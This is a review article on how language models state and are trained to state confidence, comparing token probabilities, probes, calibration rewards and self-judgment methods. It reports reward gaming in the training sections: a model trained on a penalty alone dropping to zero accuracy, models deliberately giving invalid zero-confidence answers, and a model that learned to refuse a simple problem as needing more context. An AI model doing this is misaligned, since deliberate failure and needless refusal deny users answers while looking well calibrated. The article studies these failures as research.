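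Such a gap can arise even if the number is purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model's estimates are noisy and it withholds every answer below 60%. The stated number then predicts perfectly whether the model withholds an answer, with an AUROC of 1, but might predict correctness with an AUROC of only 0.7.

Kumaran tries to rule this out by removing the part of stated confidence that token probabilities can predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate, the remainder would be noise and should predict neither, and concludes that stated confidence includes a separate component tied to commitment.

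The argument does not rule out that the stated number is a noisy estimate of correctness. If the model abstains when this estimate is low, the noise affects both the number and the decision to abstain. Removing the accurate part would then leave errors that predict abstention but not correctness, which is what Kumaran found. For example, a model that is wrongly sure that the Spey is Scotland's longest river could state 95% and stand by the answer because of the same mistaken estimate. The experiment shows that the number and the decision share something unrelated to correctness, but it is harder to say whether to call it readiness to commit or a shared error. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate of correctness can still count as confidence.

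Evidence from inside Gemma 4 31B adds some support. Right after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. Some gap is expected, because the network itself produces the decision, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it. The two probes' directions were again almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. Steering gives stronger evidence. Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence, removed its overlap with the direction for token probability, and steered the model with the remainder. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often.

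The gap also appeared in the four reasoning models, in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. But the contrast with token probabilities was weaker for these models. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where both scores were available, probably because token probabilities don't reflect uncertainty that the written reasoning has already resolved.

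### What this means for using the number

The studies conflict most directly over whether a model has usable information about its own accuracy before it reasons. Podolak and Verma say it doesn't, but Miao and Ungar used a probe to find such information before the model wrote anything. Both results can hold if the information exists but the model makes little use of it when it states a number quickly. The amount it uses depends on the model, since Gemma reached an AUROC of 0.71 without any written reasoning.

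The two Kumaran papers differ more in interpretation than in evidence. Both find a signal right after the answer that affects the stated confidence and is largely separate from token probability. The March paper calls this signal sophisticated self-evaluation, but the stated confidence is only modestly good at identifying right answers, which fits the June paper's interpretation better.

An operator who asks a model whether it stands by its answer gets a poor check on a high stated confidence, because the two replies partly share a source. Recalibrating stated confidence doesn't remove the part of it that is unrelated to correctness. When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning, token probabilities are the better score, and stated confidence adds little to them. Stated confidence typically contributed only about 2% of what Kumaran's scores jointly explained about correctness.

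Stated confidence is more useful from a reasoning model, and the DeepSeek results favour asking for it after the reasoning. An operator should still test how well it predicts whether answers are correct, rather than whether the model will defend them. The experiments on activations used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the leading commercial models form their stated confidence in the same way.

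## Training models to state their confidence

Prompting and averaging leave the model unchanged. Training can change how the model produces its confidence score, but only if the developer knows what the score should have been. The training data label each answer as right or wrong but don't include this target score.

### Learning from past accuracy

One early solution was to use the model's average accuracy on similar questions as the confidence label. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) sorted arithmetic questions into narrow types and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each type. They then fine-tuned it to follow every answer with its accuracy on that type. If GPT-3 got 30% of a type right, every answer of that type was labelled "30%". The labels were crude, as even "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low one because GPT-3 was bad at most two-digit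 multiplication.

The training questions covered only addition and subtraction. On new questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.220, compared with 0.341 for always stating the same confidence. On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155, no better than the 0.153 for a constant confidence, and its calibration was worse. It also seemed to state only percentages that had appeared in its training labels. Newer methods still transfer poorly to new kinds of questions and state a narrow set of confidence values.

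### A reward for accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each question several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models usually get a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $p$ whatever confidence the model states, so this reward does not encourage the model to report doubt. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", which gets 0.

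Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence. Let $y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one loses $c^2$, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

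The average reward is highest when $c = p$. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets 0.49 on average by stating 70%, 0.45 by stating 50% and 0.40 by stating 100%. The highest average reward for an answer is $p^2$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the Tay has a 70% chance of being right and the Spey 20%, answering "the Spey, 20%" gets only 0.04 on average.

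Without the first term, $y$, the model can get a perfect score by answering nonsense and stating 0% confidence. With the penalty alone, the average score for accurate confidence is $-p(1-p)$, which is −0.21 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right but zero for one that is certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only the penalty, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect. The first term also needs enough weight. If a right answer added only 0.5 to the score, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score higher on average than any answer with less than a 50% chance of being right.

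Like the squared penalty, a logarithmic penalty favours accurate confidence, but it grows without limit as confidence in a wrong answer approaches certainty. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, the model scores better on average by failing deliberately than by giving an answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this by having a model predict the next random draw from five options after seeing a few draws. With the logarithmic penalty, the model nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the squared penalty, it got 34.4% right. On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic penalty didn't cause this collapse, though accuracy was slightly lower, so the danger seems greatest where most answers are unlikely to be right.

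### Results with right-or-wrong labels

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with supporting paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what could be wrong, and then states its confidence.

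Compared with training on correctness alone, RLCR lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with correctness-only training. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, whereas asking the correctness-only model to write one lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

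The confidence a model was trained to state wasn't always the best score for telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On HotpotQA, average token probability over the correctness-only model's answers had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's 0.69, although its ECE was 0.36. After training on mathematics, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.67, while a separate classifier that read the correctness-only model's solutions reached 0.78 with the same ECE. However, the classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model, so it takes a lot of compute to train and run.

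In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a reward of $2c-c^2$ for right answers and $-c^2$ for wrong ones, which is the RLCR reward written differently. On factual questions, it cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

Right-or-wrong labels can also work without reinforcement learning. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, let the model answer, then read the probability $q_i$ that it gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. They train it to reduce

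$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

The loss is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its stated confidence from the probabilities it gives each number. If an answer is wrong and the model gives a probability of 0.9 to "100" and 0.1 to "50", the loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.925. The expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to the true chance of being right.

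ConfTuner needs one answer to each of 2,000 questions, and training took four minutes on four GPUs. It cut Llama 3.1 8B's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.480 to 0.041, but Qwen2.5 7B's only fell from 0.631 to 0.421, which is still very poor. The theory establishes where the loss is lowest but doesn't guarantee that training will reach that point.

### Stating doubt before or during the answer

A confidence score that comes after a long chain of reasoning is too late to save the computation spent on that reasoning. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the model to state its confidence first. The method, CoCA, samples a group of responses to each question and uses the fraction that are correct as the target for the confidence. On mathematics questions, the confidence score is available after about 10 tokens, compared with 840 for RLCR and 9,549 for a vote among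 sampled answers.

This number describes the question, not a particular answer, so it is the same for right and wrong answers to that question. It is better suited to deciding whether to pass the question to a stronger model. Its AUROC was lower than RLCR's on mathematics (0.73 against 0.85) but higher on code (0.74 against 0.67).

CoCA also shows that the goals of accuracy and calibration can conflict. When the researchers first trained a model for accuracy and then for confidence alone, it learned to refuse. For a simple vector problem with a numerical answer, it output a confidence of 0.003 and a statement that it needed more context. The researchers then trained for both goals at once, applying the accuracy reward only to the answer tokens and the calibration reward only to the confidence tokens. This reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. Compared with one combined reward for the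 whole response, separate rewards raised AUROC on code from 0.52 to 0.74 but lowered accuracy on mathematics from 52.8% to 49.9%.

Guo, Gu and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning, when there is still time to look something up. The rewards are:

| Answer | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward is $7p-2$ without the marker and $3.5p$ with it. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when $p$ is below about 57%, and a developer can move this threshold by changing the rewards.

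Across six factual datasets, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%, so about four in ten still had none. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Some of that gain probably came from formatting, because the share of responses that ended with a proper answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%.

### Using the pattern of wrong answers

CoCA's target treats all wrong answers alike. Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, argue that a model that repeats one wrong answer is in a different state from one that gives a different wrong answer every time. Their method, CogAlign, samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and adjusts the target for how widely the wrong ones spread. Its formula gives these targets for the river question:

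| Ten sampled answers | Share right | CogAlign target |
|---|---|---|
| The Spey ten times | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ten different wrong rivers | 0 | 0 |
| The Tay six times, the Spey four times | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| The Tay six times, four different wrong rivers | 0.6 | 0.66 |

The first row is hard to defend if users are supposed to read the number as the probability that the answer is right. The model is trained to state 25% confidence in an answer that was wrong every time, because it gave that answer consistently. As with faithful hedges, the number partly measures the model's consistency.

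The reward is $1 - 2\,|c - \text{target}|$, where $c$ is the stated confidence, plus 0.25 for a right answer. An absolute gap works here because each question has a fixed target. If the target were a right-or-wrong label instead, this reward would push the model toward stating 0% or 100%. For example, when an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average gap of 0.42, while stating 100% gives 0.30.

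CogAlign reduced the ECE of Llama 3 8B on its training tasks from 0.265 to 0.075. Using the simple share of right answers as the target instead reduced it to 0.102. CogAlign was also better calibrated on average on four other datasets, for both Llama and Mistral 7B, but most of that advantage came from one set of sports questions. The evidence that the more elaborate target is worth using is therefore weak.

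### Training for a listener

All these methods train the model to express its confidence with a number or a marker. Two methods from 2024 instead reward the model based on what a reader concludes from its whole response, so it can also learn to use hedges, tone and detail.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) had a model write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, acting as the listener, saw each response with the answer removed, so that it had to judge how confident the response sounded when deciding whether to accept it. Preference training then favoured right answers that the listener accepted and wrong ones that it rejected, and treated wrong answers that it accepted as the worst outcome.

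In a test, human readers accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and didn't reject significantly more right ones. The model hedged more when it was unsure, and used more detail and a more authoritative tone when it was right. It also began answering "I don't know", although nobody had directly trained it to.

The skill doesn't seem to carry over well to other ways of stating confidence. *ConfTuner* retrained LACIE on HotpotQA and asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. Llama's average AUROC over five datasets was 0.513 with LACIE training, lower than the 0.572 without it. LACIE wasn't designed for that format, so an operator who wants a usable score should train the model to give one.

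Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, extended the idea to paragraphs with many claims. They first sampled several paragraphs on a topic and had another model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama 2 7B to express degrees of confidence. The second step was reinforcement learning. A reader saw a paragraph and assigned probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the true answer.

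Suppose the paragraph is a medical note and the patient has condition A. If the note leads the reader to give A a probability of 0.6, the reward is −0.51. If the note confidently names condition B and the reader gives A only 0.05, the reward is −3.0. The logarithmic reward gives the model no incentive to fail deliberately, because the model can't choose which question the reader will face, and leaving out relevant information makes the reader's forecast worse. The trained model was better calibrated than models trained for factual accuracy, with similar accuracy. This was also true for biographies, a task it hadn't been trained on.

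More recent work has tried other ways to calibrate wording. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* rewrites finished answers. ConfTuner trains only on numbers, but the hedges of its Llama model also improved. When GPT-4o converted the hedges to percentages, their average ECE was 0.148, compared with 0.191 for the untrained model. Training on numbers may therefore provide some of the benefit of training with a listener while using far fewer resources.

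### Why the numbers stay bunched together

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence level only if the model states it during training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues examined the confidence levels that three open models state before any confidence training, a distribution they call the confidence prior. Fewer than 5% of these levels were below 50%, and the levels for wrong answers were just as concentrated at the top of the scale.

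The prior slows learning because the training signal for each number depends on how often the model states it. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of stating number $i$, $u_i$ its expected reward and $J$ the average reward over all the numbers. The gradient for that number's raw score $\eta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model can state a confidence of either 30% or 95%. The gradient towards stating 30% is about 0.0004 if the model states it once in 1,000 attempts, and 0.038, about 90 times as large, if it states it once in ten. ConfTuner's loss has a gradient of the same form. ConfTuner calculates this gradient exactly, so the model doesn't have to state a rare number before training can favour it, but the gradient towards that number is just as small.

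When Wang, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, it kept stating only a few high confidence values. ECE fell during training, but AUROC didn't rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Relying on so few values limits the benefit of training, but the RLCR model still had a higher AUROC than the untrained model over eight mathematics tests, 0.824 compared with 0.719.

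The proposed fix, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the share of right answers and its own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 0.8 for the right responses and 0.3 for the wrong ones, which averages to the true 0.6 over all 50 responses. Because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1, CalibSFT then samples equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns to state its confidence from all the sampled responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't imitate its mistakes.

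Applying CalibSFT before reinforcement learning improved the average ECE and AUROC of all five reinforcement methods tested, including RLCR and CoCA, on both mathematics and general reasoning. With RLCR, ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and AUROC rose to 0.863, with no loss of accuracy. Used alone, however, CalibSFT lowered AUROC on general reasoning from 0.657 to 0.612, so it isn't a substitute for reinforcement learning.

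### Transfer to new tasks

The table compares ECE before and after training, on tasks like those in the training data and on new ones. Each row comes from a different set of tests, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

| Method and model | Training questions | ECE on similar tasks | ECE on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B | HotpotQA | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 0.39 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.25 |
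| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| CoCA, Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 0.52 → 0.10 | Code: 0.22 → 0.16; facts: 0.58 → 0.26 |
| CogAlign, Llama 3 8B | Trivia, common sense | 0.27 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.07 |
| CalibSFT and RLCR, Qwen3 8B | Mathematics | 0.34 → 0.09 | 0.47 → 0.18 |

Training helped on new tasks in every row, but the remaining error was usually large. CogAlign is the exception, perhaps because its new tasks, such as science and sports questions, are similar to its training questions.

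The averages also hide wide variation between datasets. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.06 on trivia but 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it got only 12% of the answers right. As with token probabilities, a low ECE can be luck. The correctness-only model of Damani and colleagues always states a confidence of 85 to 100%, so its ECE is low on a set of common-sense questions that it gets about 90% right.

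Ranking can transfer better than calibration. When the HotpotQA-trained model moved from HotpotQA to new tasks, its AUROC only fell from 0.69 to 0.68, but its ECE rose sevenfold. Ranking transferred less well for the model trained on mathematics, whose AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.60. An operator with some labelled answers from the new task can recalibrate the confidence scores without changing their ranking.

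Some failures on new tasks have nothing to do with confidence. When Damani and colleagues added a short round of supervised training before RLCR on mathematics, accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%. The model often worked out the right answer but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt warning against this raised accuracy to 49.8%. The researchers suggest more varied training data as a more general remedy.

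An operator who can't train a commercial model can train a small one to rate the commercial model's answers. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with ConfTuner, rated GPT-4o's answers with an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. Average AUROC rose from 0.595 to 0.628, but about three-quarters of that gain came from one dataset of yes-or-no questions. On the other four datasets, the small model was better at setting the level of confidence than at identifying wrong answers.

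## Having the model judge and choose among its own answers

Token probabilities work best when the answer is a single letter, but most questions don't come with lettered options. One workaround is to let the model answer freely, then ask it a follow-up question about its answer that it can answer with one token. The probability of that token becomes the confidence score. This method needs no training, but the provider must return token probabilities.

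### Asking whether an answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version. The prompt repeats the question and the model's answer, then gives two options for whether the answer is correct, (A) True and (B) False. The score, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to A, usually divided by the total for A and B. For example, a model asked for Scotland's longest river might answer "the Tay". If it then assigns 0.72 to A and 0.18 to B, P(True) is 0.72/0.90, or 0.8. Probability is no longer split between wordings such as "the Tay" and "It's the Tay", because the model judges each one separately.

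Kadavath and colleagues' largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated when it judged answers from existing multiple-choice tests. Its own answers were harder to judge, probably because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 0.5 and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than ranking.

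The researchers also tried showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them. This clearly improved its judgments of short answers, but it helped less with code and worked solutions to mathematics problems. Nearly all these results are for base models, without the post-training that today's chatbots go through.

### Choosing from a lettered list

Ren and colleagues extended the idea in 2023 so that the model also picks the best of several answers. Their basic method, Sample and Select, has three steps:

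1. The model answers the question four times at a temperature of 1, and the software removes duplicates. Asking for several different answers in one reply produced worse ones.
2. The software lists the answers as A to D and asks the model for the letter of the best one.
3. The software reads the probability of each letter. The letter with the highest probability decides the answer, and its log-probability is the confidence score.

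A second method, Sample and Eval, has the model judge each answer separately instead of in a list. The model is asked whether the answer is "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", and the answer with the highest probability of "yes" is selected. This score is similar to P(True), although an answer can also score low for being unhelpful.

The hybrid method uses the list to choose an answer, discards the letter's score, and then asks the yes-or-no question about the chosen answer. The list lets the model compare answers to the same question. The yes-or-no score doesn't depend on which other answers were in the list, so it is easier to compare across questions.

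### Three faults in the letter score

Companies now sell decision models built for this kind of choice, such as TypeSafe AI's Jev and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. These models take a list of options and return a probability for each instead of writing text. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) measured an ECE of only 0.028 for Jev's choices across 22 datasets. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that the strongest decision models match reasoning models in accuracy and are better calibrated than every text-generating model it tested.

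A list of sampled answers is a harder case because several of them may be right, or none. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, tested Jev, GPT-6 Luna Decisions and Liquid AI's d1 on such lists in October. The results quantify three faults that Ren and colleagues had described.

The first fault is that the score depends on the order of the options. Munot gave each model lists of five identical copies of a correct option, so each copy should have received 0.20. In one list, Jev gave the first copy 0.43 and the fourth 0.09, while GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave the first copy 0.82. Across all lists, the average gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 17 to 79 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset.

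When several candidates are right, the probability is also split among them. Suppose the candidates are "the Tay", "the longest is the River Tay" and "the Spey", with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The top score of 0.45 suggests low confidence, although the model has put 0.90 on the Tay in total. If the samples had included only one wording of the right answer, it might have scored 0.90.

The split is often uneven, which makes it harder to correct. One question in Munot's test was whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and the model had to choose every passage that supports the answer. This required two passages, one with each birth date. All three models gave Rubin's passage at least 0.93 and Sharapova's at most 0.07. In an example from *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026), three of four candidates named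 California as the top peach-growing state, and GPT-4.1 gave about 0.90 to the first of them. An operator who sees a score of 0.45 can't tell whether the model is unsure or has divided its probability between two right answers.

Finally, a model that has only wrong answers to choose from must still choose one. When Munot removed every right option, the average probability of the top choice was still between 0.49 and 0.87. GPT-6 Luna Decisions did refuse to answer nearly half of the lists of randomly chosen options, but Jev and d1 never refused.

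Each fault has a partial remedy. For order effects, the software can shuffle the list and average each candidate's scores. Trying every order of four candidates takes 24 requests. Rotating the list is a compromise that takes only four and still puts each candidate in each position once. When Ren and colleagues tried shuffling with Google's PaLM 2, AUROC barely changed (0.532 without shuffling, 0.521 with it), so they left it out. But an average over many questions can hide large shifts in individual lists. Order seems to matter most when the options are equally good, which is common when one model wrote them all.

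Removing duplicates helps with split probability only if the software detects that two wordings mean the same thing. The hybrid method avoids split probability by not using the letter's probability as the final score. Munot's results support using the list to choose the answer. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, the list was better than separate yes-or-no questions at ranking every right option above every wrong one, and the two tied in the ninth.

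### "None of the above"

The remedy for a list of wrong answers is an extra option, E, for "none of the above". The model's answer still comes from A to D, and the probability of E only lowers the confidence score. For a selected answer $\hat{y}$, the hybrid score becomes

$$s = p(\text{Yes} \mid x, \hat{y}) - p(\text{E} \mid x, \text{list})$$

If "yes" gets 0.90 and E gets 0.05, the score is 0.85. If all the candidates are doubtful, so that "yes" gets 0.60 and E gets 0.40, the score is 0.20. The score can be negative, so it needs recalibration before it can be read as a probability.

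Models choose "none of the above" too rarely. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse, and 20 examples in the prompt didn't help. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in 28 later models. DeepSeek-V3 got 90.8% of ordinary questions right, but only 65.7% when "none of the above" was the right answer. Accuracy fell less in mathematics, probably because a model can calculate the result and check whether it is listed.

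Training can reduce models' reluctance to choose "none of the above", but it may make them choose it too often. Preference training on questions with this option raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was right, but lowered it from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none of the above" was wrong.

Even if a model never chooses E, the "none of the above" option, the probability it assigns to E can still be a useful score. Suppose that probability is 0.02 whenever the list contains a right answer and 0.10 whenever it doesn't. It then separates the two cases perfectly.

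A more serious problem is that the "none of the above" option works worst when the wrong answers are plausible. Munot's three models chose it in 93 to 100% of lists of random options. With the questions' original wrong options, they chose it for 79 to 88% of questions that require combining facts, but only 7 to 37% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights. A model's own sampled answers are more like the plausible options than the random ones.

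### The original results and a repeat in 2026

Ren and colleagues tested their methods with PaLM 2 on TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions, and on summaries of 1,000 Reddit posts.

| Score | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA AUROC | Summaries AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 48.2% | 0.398 | 0.498 |
| Length-normalized likelihood | 52.8% | 0.501 | 0.532 |
| Sample and Select | 58.3% | 0.532 | 0.467 |
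| Sample and Select, "none of the above" | 58.1% | 0.726 | 0.495 |
| Sample and Eval | 59.1% | 0.738 | 0.523 |
| Hybrid | 58.3% | 0.738 | 0.522 |
| Hybrid, "none of the above" | 58.1% | 0.753 | 0.521 |

On TruthfulQA, sequence likelihood was worse than chance, so wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. The letter score was little better than chance. Most of the improvement came from asking a yes-or-no question, and the more elaborate hybrid outperformed Sample and Eval only when it had its extra option.

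The other tests were less encouraging. None of these scores reliably distinguished good summaries from bad ones, although the summary grades were also unreliable. With GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, the hybrid had an AUROC of only 0.517. The "none of the above" versions were impossible to test with GPT-3 because OpenAI returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens.

Kapikiran and colleagues repeated the comparison in September 2026 with five newer models. They used TruthfulQA, the broad MMLU test and medical entrance questions, and had the models write their own answers. The table shows their results averaged over the three question sets. The accuracy column is for the answer chosen from the list, and the other columns are AUROCs.

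| Model | Accuracy | Length-normalized likelihood | P(True) | Sample and Select | Hybrid, "none of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 48% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38% | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 31% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The extra option raised AUROC in 11 of the 12 comparisons that the paper highlights, which cover GPT-4.1 and Ministral, and in 26 of 30 across all five models. The average gain was about 0.07 for Sample and Select and 0.02 for the hybrid, and accuracy hardly changed.

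No method was best in every case. Of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the hybrid with "none of the above" was best in five and P(True) in three. One of the two likelihood scores was best in six, a big change from 2023, when they failed. P(True) was no better than chance for GPT-OSS on all three datasets. GPT-OSS is a reasoning model, and such models may do badly when they have to give an immediate one-letter verdict, but the experiment didn't test this. The hybrid with the extra option had the most consistent results, so it is a reasonable default for an operator who has no labelled answers to test with.

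More accurate models weren't better at judging their own answers. GPT-4.1 was about twice as accurate as Ministral, but Ministral's best AUROC was higher on MMLU (0.72 compared with 0.62) and on the medical questions. The smaller model still isn't the safer choice, because a model that gets 31% right has to withhold far more answers to reach the same error rate. GPT-OSS also graded every model's answers, including its own, but it could see the official answers.

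### Comparing confidence between questions

Models tend to state the same few high confidence scores for most of their answers, which makes the answers hard to rank. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) instead show the model two questions with its answers and ask, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" They pair each question with up to 15 others at random and convert the wins and losses into ratings.

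One way to do this is the Elo system, best known from chess. If answers $i$ and $j$ have ratings $s_i$ and $s_j$, the expected chance that the model prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_j - s_i)/K}}$$

The constant $K$ also sets how far ratings move. With $K = 100$, two answers that start at 1,000 move to 1,050 and 950 after their first comparison. If they are compared again, the higher-rated answer has an expected chance of winning of 0.91. Another win would add 9 points to its rating, and a loss would subtract 91. The researchers also tried the Bradley-Terry model, which fits all the ratings at once, and TrueSkill, which also estimates how uncertain each rating is. The three methods did about equally well.

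They tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on 14 multiple-choice datasets. They measured the average accuracy as coverage grew from the most trusted answers to all answers.

| Model | Stated confidence | 15 stated confidences combined | Best rating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.872 |

Averaged over all five models, ratings beat a single stated confidence by 3.5 percentage points and combined stated confidences by 1.7. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they beat a single stated confidence by only 1.1 points and did no better than combined ones. Ratings helped most with science and mathematics, but combining stated confidences was often better for common-sense questions.

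GPT-4o's result fell from 0.872 to 0.819 when it saw the questions without its answers. This is only slightly below the 0.840 for stated confidence, so some of the signal probably comes from how hard a question looks. Asking the model to reason before each comparison didn't help.

Ratings are best for sorting a fixed batch of answers, for example to decide which ones a person should check first. They don't measure how many answers are right, because the software rescales each batch so that the lowest rating becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. To rate a new answer, the operator needs a pool of earlier ones to compare it with.

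### Training a model to judge itself

Prompts that work for one model may fail for another, so some researchers train the judgment instead. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, first tuned a model for the task, had it answer the training questions, and labelled its answers by comparing them with reference answers. They then trained a small set of extra parameters to predict the word "correct" or "wrong" after each answer. The rest of the model stayed fixed, so learning to judge couldn't change how it answered. The final score is

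$$g = (1-\alpha)\,\log P_{\text{norm}}(\hat{y} \mid x) + \alpha \log P(\text{correct} \mid x, \hat{y})$$

Here $P_{\text{norm}}$ is the length-normalized likelihood and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, the method raised AUROC from 0.746 to 0.803. It requires no repeated sampling after training. The tests used GPT-2 and OPT, which are small models by today's standards.

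Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". When the model was trained only on trivia, its predictions had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions but only 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. Also training it on that task raised the second figure to 0.853.

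Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B either to state their confidence in one answer or to say which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training GPT-4.1 mini to state its confidence raised its average AUROC by 0.17 on new questions of the same kinds, without changing its accuracy. But models trained on one task didn't reliably improve at the other. Training on both together gave broader gains, so a developer who wants both kinds of judgment should train for both.

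### When a second look by the same model helps

A model's check of its own answer is useful only if it adds something the first attempt lacked. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compares a P(True)-style check with two scores that need no second request: sequence likelihood ("summed" in the table) and its length-normalized version ("averaged"), both converted into probabilities over the options. The table gives AUROCs for five small models on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

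| Model | ARC, averaged | ARC, summed | ARC, self-check | TruthfulQA, averaged | TruthfulQA, summed | TruthfulQA, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
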